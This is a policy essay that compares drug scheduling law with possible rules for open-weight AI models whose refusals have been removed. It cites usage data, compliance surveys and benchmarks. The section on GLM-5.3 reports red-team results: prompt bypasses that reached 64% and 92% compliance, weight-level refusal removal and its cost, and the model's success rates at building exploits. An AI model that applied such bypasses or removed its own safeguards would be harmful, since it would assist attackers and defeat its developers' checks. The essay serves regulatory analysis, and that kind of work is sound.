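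The few drugs that have left Schedule I mostly did so as patented products. In 1986 the DEA moved a synthetic version of THC, marijuana's main psychoactive ingredient, to Schedule II after the FDA approved it. The change covered only that product, a solution in sesame oil inside a soft gelatin capsule, and THC itself remained in Schedule I.

HHS's test avoids the circularity by counting clinical experience, but someone has to gain that experience first. With marijuana, patients and doctors gained it under state laws that conflicted with federal law. A Schedule I drug that no state allows has no such record, so the newer test doesn't help it.

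A law that put every refusal-removed variant in its top tier until someone proved a legitimate use would create the same circular problem as drug scheduling, because the restriction would hinder the research needed for that proof. People can currently download these variants freely and use them for many purposes, so a regulator could collect evidence before restricting anything. Once restrictions were in place, the regulator would need a way to admit new uses. For example, it could let an organisation try a restricted variant for a stated purpose for a year, on condition that the organisation published the results.

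### What people use refusal-removed variants for

Neither test for accepted medical use would suit a model variant without changes. A variant would easily meet the requirement that marijuana failed, since every copy of a file is identical. The controlled studies would be harder to provide, because few people have compared how well security testers or content moderators work with and without such a variant. The first step of HHS's test would not work because it depends on licensed practitioners. The nearest workable standard would require both real use by accountable organisations and some credible evidence that the variant helps.

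Supporters of these variants cite at least six uses, and much of the evidence is testimony or signs of demand. Safety research is the best-supported use. The Drexel survey required running altered models to measure how often they comply, and Anthropic needed a helpful-only model for its influence-campaign test. To test whether a new safeguard survives tampering, researchers must also try to remove it, and they produce a refusal-removed variant whenever they succeed.

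Security testing is a plausible use for a similar reason. Testers attack a client's systems with permission, and a model that won't write attack code is of limited help to them. The security executive in the National Public Radio story made this argument. A terrorism researcher in the same story described simulating attacks, which is a serious purpose, but the story supports it with only one person's account. Moderation teams could use the variants to write examples of threats, scams and abuse for training a filter. The logic is sound, but showing that the artificial examples improve the filter would require a comparison with filters trained on real posts.

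Limits on fiction and needless refusals affect far more people. Novelists write about murder and abuse, and some adults want sexual stories that mainstream services decline to produce. Ordinary models also sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. These complaints are real, but their weight depends on how often current models still refuse, which changes with each release.

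The broadest evidence on actual use comes from 10a Labs, which searched a large code-sharing site for software built on models with their refusals removed and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. The rest included sexual role-play, storytelling and coding tools. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

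10a Labs classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. That category covered software for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 1,232 (75%) were ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

10a Labs reported no category for clearly legitimate software, so a harmless writing aid and a thinly disguised fraud tool could both count as ambiguous. The 75% therefore can't be read as the legitimate share. The 25% is uncertain too, because a program's stated purpose doesn't show what people do with it, and the definition is broad enough to include some lawful material. The figures also count programs, not users. Together the applications had about 11,600 "stars", which users of the site give to projects they like, or roughly seven each, so many of the programs may have hardly any users.

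A single model can have both legitimate and harmful uses. One company commissioned a model with its refusals removed and sells access to it. 10a Labs found 77 projects that used the company's service or the model, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a chatbot for cybercriminals. A regulator who asked only whether the model had any legitimate use would have to conclude that it did.

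### Whether the purpose needs this variant

A stricter test would also include whether the work could be done without a refusal-removed variant. Drug law doesn't go this far, because patients respond differently and doctors need a choice, so a medicine can have an accepted use even when other drugs treat the same condition. The stricter test is fairer for models, since the alternatives are often close substitutes. An ordinary model may be enough, or a developer may offer vetted customers a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.1.

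| Claimed use | What might serve instead | Where a refusal-removed variant may still be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Vetted access to a developer's model | The client forbids sending its data to an outside company |
| Moderation data | Real posts, or vetted access | Providers will not generate the material at all |
| Counter-terrorism simulation | Vetted access for government teams | Secret work on networks cut off from the internet |
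| Safety research | A developer's helpful-only model | Studies of tampering, or of the variants already in circulation |
| Fiction | An ordinary model, or a service for adults | Private work on themes that no service accepts |
| Needless refusals | A better-trained ordinary model | Offline work for which no suitable ordinary model exists |

By these judgments, only some safety research inherently needs a variant with its refusals removed. The other claims of need depend on circumstances, mainly secrecy, privacy and whether a provider will agree. Even when someone needs such a variant, it doesn't have to be publicly downloadable. A government laboratory, for example, could make its own and keep it on a closed network.

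Convenience also explains part of the demand. A single family of models with their refusals removed powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because one popular distribution service makes it easy to install. The developers might still have rejected an ordinary model, but many evidently took the altered model that was easiest to get.

The weakness of the stricter test is its reliance on AI companies. Vetted access lets a developer choose its customers, record what they ask and withdraw the service later. A small university team, or a researcher investigating that same developer, may never be granted access. A regulator should not count vetted access as an alternative unless independent applicants can obtain it on reasonable terms. The test should also apply only to the top tier, because demanding proof of necessity is excessive for a weak variant that adds little to what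 anyone can already do.

### Who could certify a use

Drug law can leave much of the judgment about individual cases to doctors, who train for years and can lose their licences. HHS relied on that supervision when it counted state marijuana programmes as evidence. According to DEA, ten jurisdictions require practitioners to complete specific training before recommending marijuana, and two require an exam. No profession has this role for AI models. Many security testers hold private certificates, but they generally need no licence to practise, and nobody licenses AI safety researchers or novelists.

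Institutions are the most practical substitute. A university, security company or online platform could register a purpose, name the people responsible for it and accept inspections. The regulator would publish a list of recognised purposes so that each applicant did not have to argue the case anew. AI developers could supply evidence about what their models can do, but they should not certify, because they compete with the free variants and may prefer customers to buy access from them. The marijuana hearing also suggests that a regulator should hear from the people who use a restricted item as well as from those who want it banned.

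The April 2026 order shows how certification could work when the restricted item is the same in everyone's hands. Marijuana under a state medical licence is in Schedule III, while identical marijuana without one is in Schedule I. A model file could likewise fall under lighter rules when a registered laboratory holds it than when an anonymous user does. The duties would have to suit software, however. *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* (Jackson, 2026) argues that the rules now disrupting state-licensed cannabis businesses make sense for pharmaceuticals but not for a plant. Rules copied from pharmacies would suit a downloadable file even less.

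Institutional certification would leave out people who work alone. A novelist has no employer to vouch for the book, and an official who decided which novels justified a less restricted model would come uncomfortably close to censoring them. It would be better to leave variants unrestricted for individual users unless tests show that the variants add serious danger.

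## Misuse potential: measuring how dangerous a variant is

A regulator that wanted to restrict only dangerous variants would need a way to tell them from weak ones. Drug law leaves "potential for abuse" undefined, but researchers have spent decades developing tests for it.

### How researchers test drugs

Most of the tests measure how much animals or people want a drug. In a self-administration study, researchers place a tube in a rat or monkey's vein and let the animal press a lever for a dose. They often train the animal with a commonly abused drug such as cocaine and then switch to the new one. If the animal presses much more than it would for salt water, the new drug is probably rewarding. Researchers can also raise the number of presses required for each dose until the animal gives up, which shows how hard it will work for the drug.

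A drug discrimination study tests whether a new drug feels like a known one. An animal learns to press one lever after an injection of the known drug and another after a placebo. Researchers then inject the new drug and see which lever the animal chooses. This method is especially useful for hallucinogens, because animals rarely give themselves LSD even though people take it.

For a new medicine that acts on the brain, the FDA may also want a study of how much recreational drug users like it. On separate days, each volunteer takes a placebo, the new drug and a drug that is already scheduled, without knowing which is which, and rates how much they like the effect from 0 to 100. The scheduled drug also serves as a check on the study, because if the volunteers don't like it more than the placebo, their scores for the new drug mean little.

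Lasmiditan, a migraine medicine that the FDA approved in 2019, shows how the comparison leads to a schedule. Volunteers liked it more than a placebo but less than alprazolam (Xanax), a Schedule IV sedative, and the DEA put it in Schedule V. The lower schedules depend on comparisons between drugs, and a liking study at least provides a measured comparison.

Agencies also use evidence from outside the laboratory, including police seizures, overdose deaths and calls to poison centres. This evidence shows how people use a drug, but only after the harm has occurred. Raw counts depend on both a drug's danger and how many people take it, so a very dangerous drug with few users may cause fewer deaths than a milder one with millions.

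The liking study is the best of these methods to copy for models, though measuring a different outcome. Researchers could give volunteers a difficult but harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and assign them at random to three groups. One group would use the variant, one would use a model that is already available (the equivalent of the known drug), and one would use only a search engine (the placebo). Such trials are too slow for hundreds of new variants a month, so a regulator would have to reserve them for a few reference models and use automated tests for the rest.

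### The 2010 ranking of drug harms

*Drug Harms in the UK* (2010), by David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips, tried to compare drugs directly by the harm they cause, which is different from how much people want them. Nutt had chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs until the home secretary dismissed him in 2009 for publicly criticising government policy. He then founded an independent committee, whose members scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm at a one-day workshop with two outside specialists.

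Nine of the criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and injury. The group gave the worst drug on each criterion a score of 100 and scored the others in proportion. It then weighted each criterion by how much it mattered and added up the weighted scores.

| Drug | Overall harm score | UK class |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | Not controlled |
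| Heroin | 55 | A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Not controlled |
| Cannabis | 20 | B |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A |
| LSD | 7 | A |

The scores had almost no relation to the drugs' legal classes, with a correlation of 0.04. Alcohol scored highest because of its harm to people other than the drinker, which accounted for 46 of its 72 points. Crack cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine scored highest for harm to users.

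Critics objected to both the method and the use of a single score. Rolles and Measham (2011), in *Questioning the Method and Utility of Ranking Drug Harms in Drug Policy*, argued that the ranking did not separate the harm a drug does from the harm caused by its legal status. Heroin users who catch infections from shared needles, for example, are harmed partly by how the law makes them obtain and use the drug. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing Drug Scheduling Decisions on Scientific Ranking of Harmfulness*, rejected building schedules on such a ranking. The scores also came from a small group whose chairman had a public dispute with the government over this question.

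The method does make its judgments visible, so a reader who thinks crime deserves less weight can change that weight and see whether the ranking changes. A larger panel of experts from across the European Union later ranked the drugs in much the same order. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result depended on one group, although experts who have read the same research may share its mistakes.

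For a regulator, the most serious problem with the ranking is that it describes harm under present conditions. Alcohol scores highly partly because so many people drink it, so the ranking is a poor guide to how a rarer drug would compare if as many people took it. A score for models should therefore separate the danger of a single use from the number of users. It should also score each kind of harm separately and rate the variant by its highest score, because an average would give a moderate rating to a variant that is useless for biology but excellent at hacking.

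### A formula for models

For any one kind of harm, a regulator could estimate a variant's misuse potential from three numbers:

**misuse potential = (willingness × capability) − baseline**

Willingness is the share of harmful requests the variant tries to answer. Capability is how often its answers work, on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline is the best result the same person could get from something already available, such as another model or a search engine, calculated the same way. If the variant does worse than the baseline, it adds nothing and scores zero.

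Some evaluators already measure capability and safeguards separately. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave separate findings on each when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

The following figures are invented to show how the formula works. They assume that the best available alternative scores 6.

| Variant | Willingness | Capability | Product | Misuse potential |
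|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small old model, refusals removed | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capable model as released | 0.10 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| The same capable model, refusals removed | 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Similar model never taught the dangerous material, refusals removed | 0.95 | 8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

The small old model answers every request but adds nothing to what someone planning misuse could already do, because its answers rarely work. If a law ranked the four models only by how often they answer harmful requests, this one would rank as the most dangerous.

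The second row understates the capable model's danger because people can ask more than once. If each rewording of a request had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time, and the model's product would be 26 instead of 4. For a person that persistent, removing the refusals adds 12 points, from 26 to 38, so most of the danger was already present in the original model. The formula therefore gives different results for casual and determined users, and a regulator would have to specify which kind of user it assumes.

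The multiplication is also a simplification. A model may be more willing to answer easy requests than hard ones, and 40 working phishing emails are less dangerous than 40 working attacks on a power station. It would be better to calculate a separate figure for each group of similarly serious tasks and to publish the factors along with the result.

### How often altered models comply

The Drexel survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, shows how much work it takes to measure a model's willingness to comply. On a set of 50 requests, altered models complied 80.0% of the time and unmodified ones 19.2%. An AI model drafted the requests, and the survey's author edited them by hand. The author avoided well-known test sets because the people who altered the models might have trained them on those questions. Nearly all of the requests were plain, with no trick to get past a refusal.

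The requests varied widely in seriousness. Some asked for help with fraud or manipulation, while others tested Chinese rules on social stability or the labelling of deepfakes. Answering the second kind may break a Chinese regulation without helping anyone hurt people. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, and this figure is more relevant to a schedule than the overall average. Compliance rose least on requests for biased or stereotyped material.

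The author used another AI model, GPT-5, to decide whether each answer complied, and counted partial answers as compliance. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5 and the author agreed 99.7% of the time. Another model the author tried as a grader agreed only 68.3% of the time. A careless choice of grader could therefore move an unchanged variant across a legal threshold.

The comparison group was also small. It had only five unmodified models, too few to compare each of the 20 altered models with its own original. One of the five complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. These limitations cast little doubt on the main finding, since the gap is about 60 percentage points, but they make the survey a poor basis for a rule with a precise cut-off, such as 70% compliance.

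### What GLM-5.3 can do

Tests of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, also measured capability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected security teams because of its hacking ability. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with those of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

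In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post on the study's figures, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, of 100 tasks that involved taking control of other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero on that test.

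Even small percentages like those matter, because an attacker can run a model many times and needs only one success. In one session, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. The eight hours of computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

Outside testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 was a step up for open-weight models. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 similarly but judged it about four months behind the best US models, a larger gap than Anthropic's figures suggest.

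The scores themselves depend heavily on how the tester counts. Three organisations have published ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3:

| Tester | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed model in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks, as a share of all attempts | 12% | 14% |
| Z.ai | The company's own scoring | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with credit for partial progress | 61.1% | 100% |

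The Z.ai figures come from the journalists Baptista and Chen, and the closed model in that comparison is Mythos 5, a later version than the one Anthropic used. The three percentages are consistent with one another because they measure different things. Partial progress matters if the user is an expert who can finish the attack, while a novice needs the model to complete it. CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, makes this distinction clearer by reporting the number of tasks in which a model reached each milestone on the way to a finished attack. A regulator should publish results in that form and set separate thresholds for helping experts and helping novices.

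### How much removing the refusals added

Fasano and colleagues also tested how easily people could get past GLM-5.3's refusals. They tried three simple techniques 50 times each in a simulated setting. Two left the weights unchanged, and the model complied 64% of the time with one and 92% with the other. The third removed the refusals from the weights, and the model complied every time. The attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

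The results for plain requests were very different. According to Vonk, the original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused between 2% and 12%. The work cost the team about $4,400, and they estimated that experienced people could do it for about $1,200.

Putting these results into the formula shows roughly what the altered version added. If complete attacks succeed 12% of the time, a person making plain requests would get about one success per hundred attempts from the original and about 11 from the altered version. A person using the better of the two bypass techniques would already get about 11 from the original, and removing the refusals would raise that to 12. These figures are only estimates, because the calculation combines separate tests and assumes that willingness and success are independent.

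The estimates suggest that restricting only the variant has a weakness. For a competent attacker, most of the added danger came when Z.ai published the original GLM-5.3 weights, because few other downloadable models were nearly as capable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 reached the most severe outcome on none of 41 exploit tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the top closed models. A rule that restricted altered versions of GLM-5.3 but not the original would mainly affect people who could not find another way around the refusals or would not bother to.

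Those people may still matter, since most fraudsters are not experts. But GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, and someone who can rent that hardware and run the model can probably learn a simple bypass too. The case for restricting a variant is stronger when the original model resists such bypasses well, or when somebody offers the variant as an easy-to-use online service.

### Side effects of removing refusals

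Altering a model could damage its other abilities and so lower its capability score, but the evidence so far suggests that the damage is often small. Fasano and colleagues found no drop in GLM-5.3's performance on science questions after they removed its refusals. In the Drexel survey, 2.6% of the altered models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither.

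Tests with short questions may miss some of the damage. A cyberattack can take a model a hundred steps, and an extra 1% chance of failure at each step would leave it about a 37% chance of completing them all. Evaluators should therefore run the original and the variant on the same long tasks before assuming they are equally capable. This comparison would also show whether removal has made the model less reliable in other ways. Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, so someone who tested only an altered version might wrongly blame the alteration.

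A practical schedule would presume that a variant is as capable as its original unless tests show otherwise. A regulator could then act on a new variant within days, and people who share a badly damaged variant could have it moved to a lower tier by showing that it is less capable.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also reduce misuse potential by removing texts on dangerous subjects from the pre-training data. The model is then much less capable in those subjects, even if someone later removes its refusals.

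In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on either filtered or unfiltered text. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. One version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training set. In another, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in part of the training data and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

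The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on another 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, across 10,000 rounds of weight adjustments. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred rounds.

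Filtering does not help much if the user can supply the missing information. When the researchers put relevant text in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tested held up when an attacker combined further training with supplied documents. A regulator should therefore test a variant with the search tools people would normally attach to it, because testing the model alone could put it in too low a tier.

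The experiment also used small models, which the team trained only until the unfiltered one correctly answered half of a set of four-choice biology questions. Guessing would get a quarter right. The questions covered harmless knowledge related to weapons work and did not test whether anyone could do that work. The results do not rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology it still knew.

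Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking or fraud. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts, which appear in documents that a filter can find. Hacking draws on the same understanding of software that makes a model good at programming, and a fraudster mostly needs fluent writing. Developers also have to filter before pre-training, so filtering can't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Still, if a developer could show that its filtering worked, the regulator would have a reason to put even variants of its model with their refusals removed in a lower tier for biology.

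### A baseline that moves

The baseline in the formula changes faster than anything comparable in drug law. A model's misuse potential falls when people can freely download something better, because the older model no longer adds much, whereas heroin did not become safer when fentanyl reached the market. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A placement based on today's alternatives could be out of date within a year, so each placement should expire unless new tests support it.

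A moving baseline can also lead a regulator to treat equally dangerous variants differently. Suppose two people publish such variants on consecutive days. If the first counts as already available, the second adds no danger, so the regulator would restrict only the first. The regulator could treat both alike by leaving restricted variants out of the baseline, but this would overstate the benefit of restriction if copies of the first remained easy to find. It would be better to leave them out when classifying a new variant, then check regularly whether restriction has made the listed variants harder to get. If it hasn't, heavy penalties for sharing them would be hard to justify.

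Reports of actual misuse could eventually correct the laboratory estimates, as overdose records do for drugs. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the AI writer Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Lambert took this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer. Investigators also usually have no test, comparable to a hospital's blood test for fentanyl, that would show which model wrote a piece of malicious code.

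## How drug law tries to cover chemical near-copies

A schedule that lists drugs one by one controls only those drugs. A chemist who adds a few atoms to a listed molecule can often make a compound that acts much the same way, and selling it stays legal until officials list it too. In 1979 heroin users in southern California began dying from a powder that turned out to be alpha-methylfentanyl, fentanyl with one small group of atoms added. The DEA put it in Schedule I in 1981. Within a few years underground chemists were making 3-methylfentanyl, which has the same extra group in a different place.

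Near-copies can also be more dangerous than the drugs they imitate, because nobody has tested them. In 1982 a badly made batch of a then-legal relative of the painkiller pethidine left several Californians with permanent Parkinson's-like symptoms.

When a law lists drugs by name, anyone can check whether a compound is covered. Lawmakers have tried to reach compounds outside the list by letting juries judge their similarity to listed drugs, listing new drugs quickly, banning whole chemical families, and banning anything with a certain effect. These methods cover more than a list does, but they make the law less certain or less accurate. Lawmakers would face the same tradeoff in restricting AI model variants that have had their refusals removed.

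### Judging similarity in court

Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Federal Analogue Act, in 1986. It allows prosecutors to treat an unlisted compound as a Schedule I drug if it is an analogue and the defendant meant people to consume it. An analogue must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a substantially similar or greater stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect, or the defendant must have claimed or intended that it would.

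The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether a compound must meet both conditions, but most courts require both. If a similar effect alone were enough, the Act might cover drinks that contain alcohol or caffeine.

The condition about human consumption led sellers to label their products "not for human consumption" and call them bath salts, incense or plant food. Such a label does not protect a seller if other evidence shows what the product was for, but it gives the prosecution one more thing to prove.

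Defendants have often argued that the Act is too vague to be fair. Chemists have no agreed measure of when two structures are substantially similar, so each side can usually find an expert to support it. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a compound called AET because the Act was too vague, after hearing that DEA's own chemists had disagreed about whether AET was similar enough. Appeals courts have nearly always upheld the Act, but a jury's verdict settles only that case, so a second jury can reach the opposite conclusion about the same compound.

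In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a defendant must know to be convicted. Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts" to a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, and told a buyer that they had effects like those of illegal stimulants. He said he did not know that the law treated them as controlled drugs. The trial court had essentially told the jury it was enough that he intended people to consume a substance with those effects.

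The Supreme Court required more, and gave prosecutors two ways to prove it. They can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, under either the schedules or the Analogue Act, even if the defendant did not know which substance it was. Or they can show that the defendant knew the structure and effects that made the substance an analogue, in which case not knowing the law is no defense. Prosecutors can rely on indirect evidence of knowledge, such as the defendant hiding shipments or lying to the police.

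The ruling also weakened the complaint that the law is vague, since the Court reasoned that a knowledge requirement protects people who could not have known they were breaking the law. That requirement gives less protection to a careful chemist who knows all of a compound's relevant features, including its exact structure, and honestly believes it is not similar enough to count. The chemist must still guess whether a jury will agree.

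Knowing a drug's effects does not establish knowledge of its chemical structure, because compounds with quite different structures can affect the body in similar ways. In 2015, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote the opinion overturning the convictions of two Oklahoma shopkeepers who had sold synthetic cannabis as incense. The trial judge had let the jury infer that they knew the drug's structure from their knowledge of its effects, so prosecutors did not have to prove knowledge of the structure separately, though it was half of the test.

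Police and prosecutors found the Federal Analogue Act too slow for fentanyl analogues. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that federal law enforcement officials did not expect either analogue prosecutions or listing compounds individually to deter people from inventing new ones. One weakness is that the Act applies only after someone has sold the compound and a jury has heard the experts. A similar law on models would protect people who unknowingly download a renamed copy of a restricted variant, but developers and hosts would know little in advance about which files they could share.

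### Listing a drug in an emergency

In 1984, partly in response to the Californian fentanyls, Congress gave the government the power to schedule drugs temporarily. DEA must find that temporary scheduling is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It considers only three of the usual eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. DEA must notify the health department and publish its intention at least 30 days before issuing the order. The order can last two years, and DEA can extend it by one year if permanent scheduling is under way.

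Emergency orders have few safeguards, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts cannot review them as they review permanent placements. The Supreme Court said in 1991 that a criminal defendant could still challenge the order, but this does not help a business or laboratory that wants an answer before risking prosecution.

DEA's handling of kratom shows how the emergency power works against a series of near-copies. Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and a sedative in large ones. In 2016 DEA announced that it would temporarily schedule the leaf's two best-known active chemicals, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), but it withdrew the plan after many people objected. Manufacturers then began selling concentrated 7-OH, which they can make from mitragynine, and later compounds derived from 7-OH. Shops sold these products as tablets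 and sweets.

In July 2026, DEA published two notices, one on 7-OH and the other on three related compounds. *DEA targets synthetic kratom-related products mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15, and MGM-16* (Malkin, 2026) describes the order that followed on 25 August, less than eight weeks after the announcement.

| Compound | On sale by July 2026? | DEA's action |
|---|---|---|
| 7-OH | Yes | July notice covering amounts above a threshold; not in the August order |
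| Mitragynine pseudoindoxyl | Yes | Schedule I from 25 August, in any amount |
| MGM-15 | Yes | Schedule I from 25 August, in any amount |
| MGM-16 | DEA found no sales, but one seller had listed it as coming soon | Schedule I from 25 August, in any amount |

DEA acted against MGM-16 before anyone was known to have sold it. It argued that listing MGM-15 alone would leave a loophole that manufacturers were "already poised to exploit". The seller's advertisement made this a reasonable prediction. But two of the three factors concern existing abuse, and there is none for a compound that nobody has bought, so DEA had to rely on animal tests and on MGM-16's resemblance to the other two compounds.

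Some of the evidence on the wider trade was also thin. According to Malkin, DEA cited about two million users by 2022. That is close to the federal drug survey's estimate for all kratom use that year, so it shows little about how many people took the three synthetic compounds. The evidence of potency was stronger. DEA put MGM-15 and MGM-16 at roughly 50 to 240 times the potency of morphine, and animals given the compounds showed signs of physical dependence.

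The 7-OH notice was harder to write because the leaf naturally contains traces of the chemical. DEA proposed to exempt the plant if 7-OH made up no more than 0.05% of its dry weight. A processed product would be illegal above the same percentage, or if it held more than one milligram "in the article". Malkin points out that DEA did not define "article". Suppose a bottle holds 30 tablets, each weighing 1.2 grams and containing half a milligram of 7-OH. Each tablet is below both limits, but the bottle contains 15 milligrams, so the product would be legal only if "article" means the tablet rather than the bottle. The health department took comments on the thresholds until 10 September.

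Emergency orders can only put a drug in Schedule I, the strictest tier, even when the evidence might support a milder one. In August 2026 DEA went ahead with an emergency placement for SR-17018, an opioid that came out of publicly funded research into safer treatments for pain and dependence. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) warns that the order could obstruct that research. The group campaigns against strict drug laws, but its concern follows directly from the lack of a milder emergency option.

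An AI model regulator would probably need an emergency power too, and could avoid this fault by allowing temporary placement in any tier. Eight weeks, though fast for drug law, is still too slow for judging model files one at a time.

### Banning a chemical family

Until February 2018, DEA mostly listed fentanyl-like compounds by name. One federal researcher and at least one prosecutor compared this work to "whack-a-mole", according to GAO. That month, DEA issued an emergency order covering every "fentanyl-related substance", which it defined by chemical structure. A compound fell into Schedule I if it differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change and was not already on another schedule.

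The order was due to expire after two years. DEA could not make it permanent by the ordinary route, which requires findings about a drug's effects and medical use, because nobody had studied most of the compounds. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* cites January 2020 testimony from the health department suggesting that such findings were not feasible for so many substances. Congress extended the order several times, first to May 2021 and eventually to September 2025. In July 2025 it put the whole family in Schedule I permanently through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act).

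The Act keeps the five changes from the 2018 order. Fentanyl has a central piperidine ring (a ring containing a nitrogen atom) with other groups attached to each end.

| Part of the fentanyl molecule | Change that brings a compound into the family |
|---|---|
| Ring at the end of the phenethyl group, a short chain attached to the piperidine ring | Any other single ring in its place |
| Phenethyl group as a whole | Adding any of eight kinds of chemical group |
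| Piperidine ring | Adding any of ten kinds of chemical group |
| Aniline ring, at the other end of the molecule | Any other single aromatic ring in its place |
| Propionyl group, next to the aniline ring | Any other group of the same general type (acyl) |

A compound may combine several of these changes, so the possibilities multiply. As an illustration, if each of the five places allowed 30 versions, counting the original, there would be 30⁵, or 24.3 million, combinations. *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FDA officials gave GAO a similar estimate: the family might contain close to 24 million chemicals, depending on which changes count as valid. The Congressional Research Service says only "thousands". The difference hardly matters for the law, since no agency could evaluate even thousands of chemicals one at a time. DEA asked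 the health department to start evaluating these substances in April 2019, and the first results arrived in July 2020.

The Act lets the Attorney General publish a list of compounds that fit the definition. The list helps people find out what the law covers, but an unlisted compound that fits the definition is still illegal. The Act also excludes compounds that already have their own entry on the schedules, so medicines related to fentanyl, such as the anaesthetic sufentanil, stay in Schedule II.

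A family definition is much simpler for a prosecutor to use than the Analogue Act. A chemist testifies about the compound's structure, and nobody has to show that it affects the brain. The definition can also make laboratory work easier. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026) explains that the standard laboratory method cannot always tell para-fluorofentanyl from ortho-fluorofentanyl, which differ only in the position of one fluorine atom. Both compounds fit the family definition, so the position doesn't matter.

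The main objection to defining drugs by structure is that structure is an imperfect guide to effect. Benzylfentanyl has a chain one carbon atom shorter than fentanyl's, and scientists have found that it has no potential for abuse. DEA knew this, so it wrote the definition to exclude benzylfentanyl, which it regulates separately as an ingredient for making fentanyl. It could not make similar exceptions for compounds that nobody had tested.

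GAO warned in 2021 that the family could include compounds with unknown medical uses or unknown risk of abuse, but that does not show how many are harmless. Opponents of the HALT Fentanyl Act cited early FDA tests of a few dozen compounds in the family. Some appeared to have little or no opioid effect, and one seemed to act like naloxone, the drug that reverses overdoses. The tests are enough to show that the definition covers some compounds that do not belong in Schedule I, but the sample was too small to show what share of the family is harmless, particularly as the FDA chose compounds that had turned up on the street.

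A government working group had proposed a quick way to remove compounds found to have no potential for abuse. Congress left it out of the final Act but adopted some of the group's ideas for making research easier. A harmless compound can still leave Schedule I through the ordinary process, but few people have a reason to pay for the studies. Until then, the full penalties apply. Bureaucracy Times reports that trafficking 100 grams or more of a fentanyl analogue carries a ten-year minimum sentence. The threshold for a mixture containing fentanyl itself is 400 grams, so a dealer could face the ten-year minimum for a smaller amount of a weaker drug. Civil rights groups told GAO that they feared long sentences for trace amounts and wider racial disparities.

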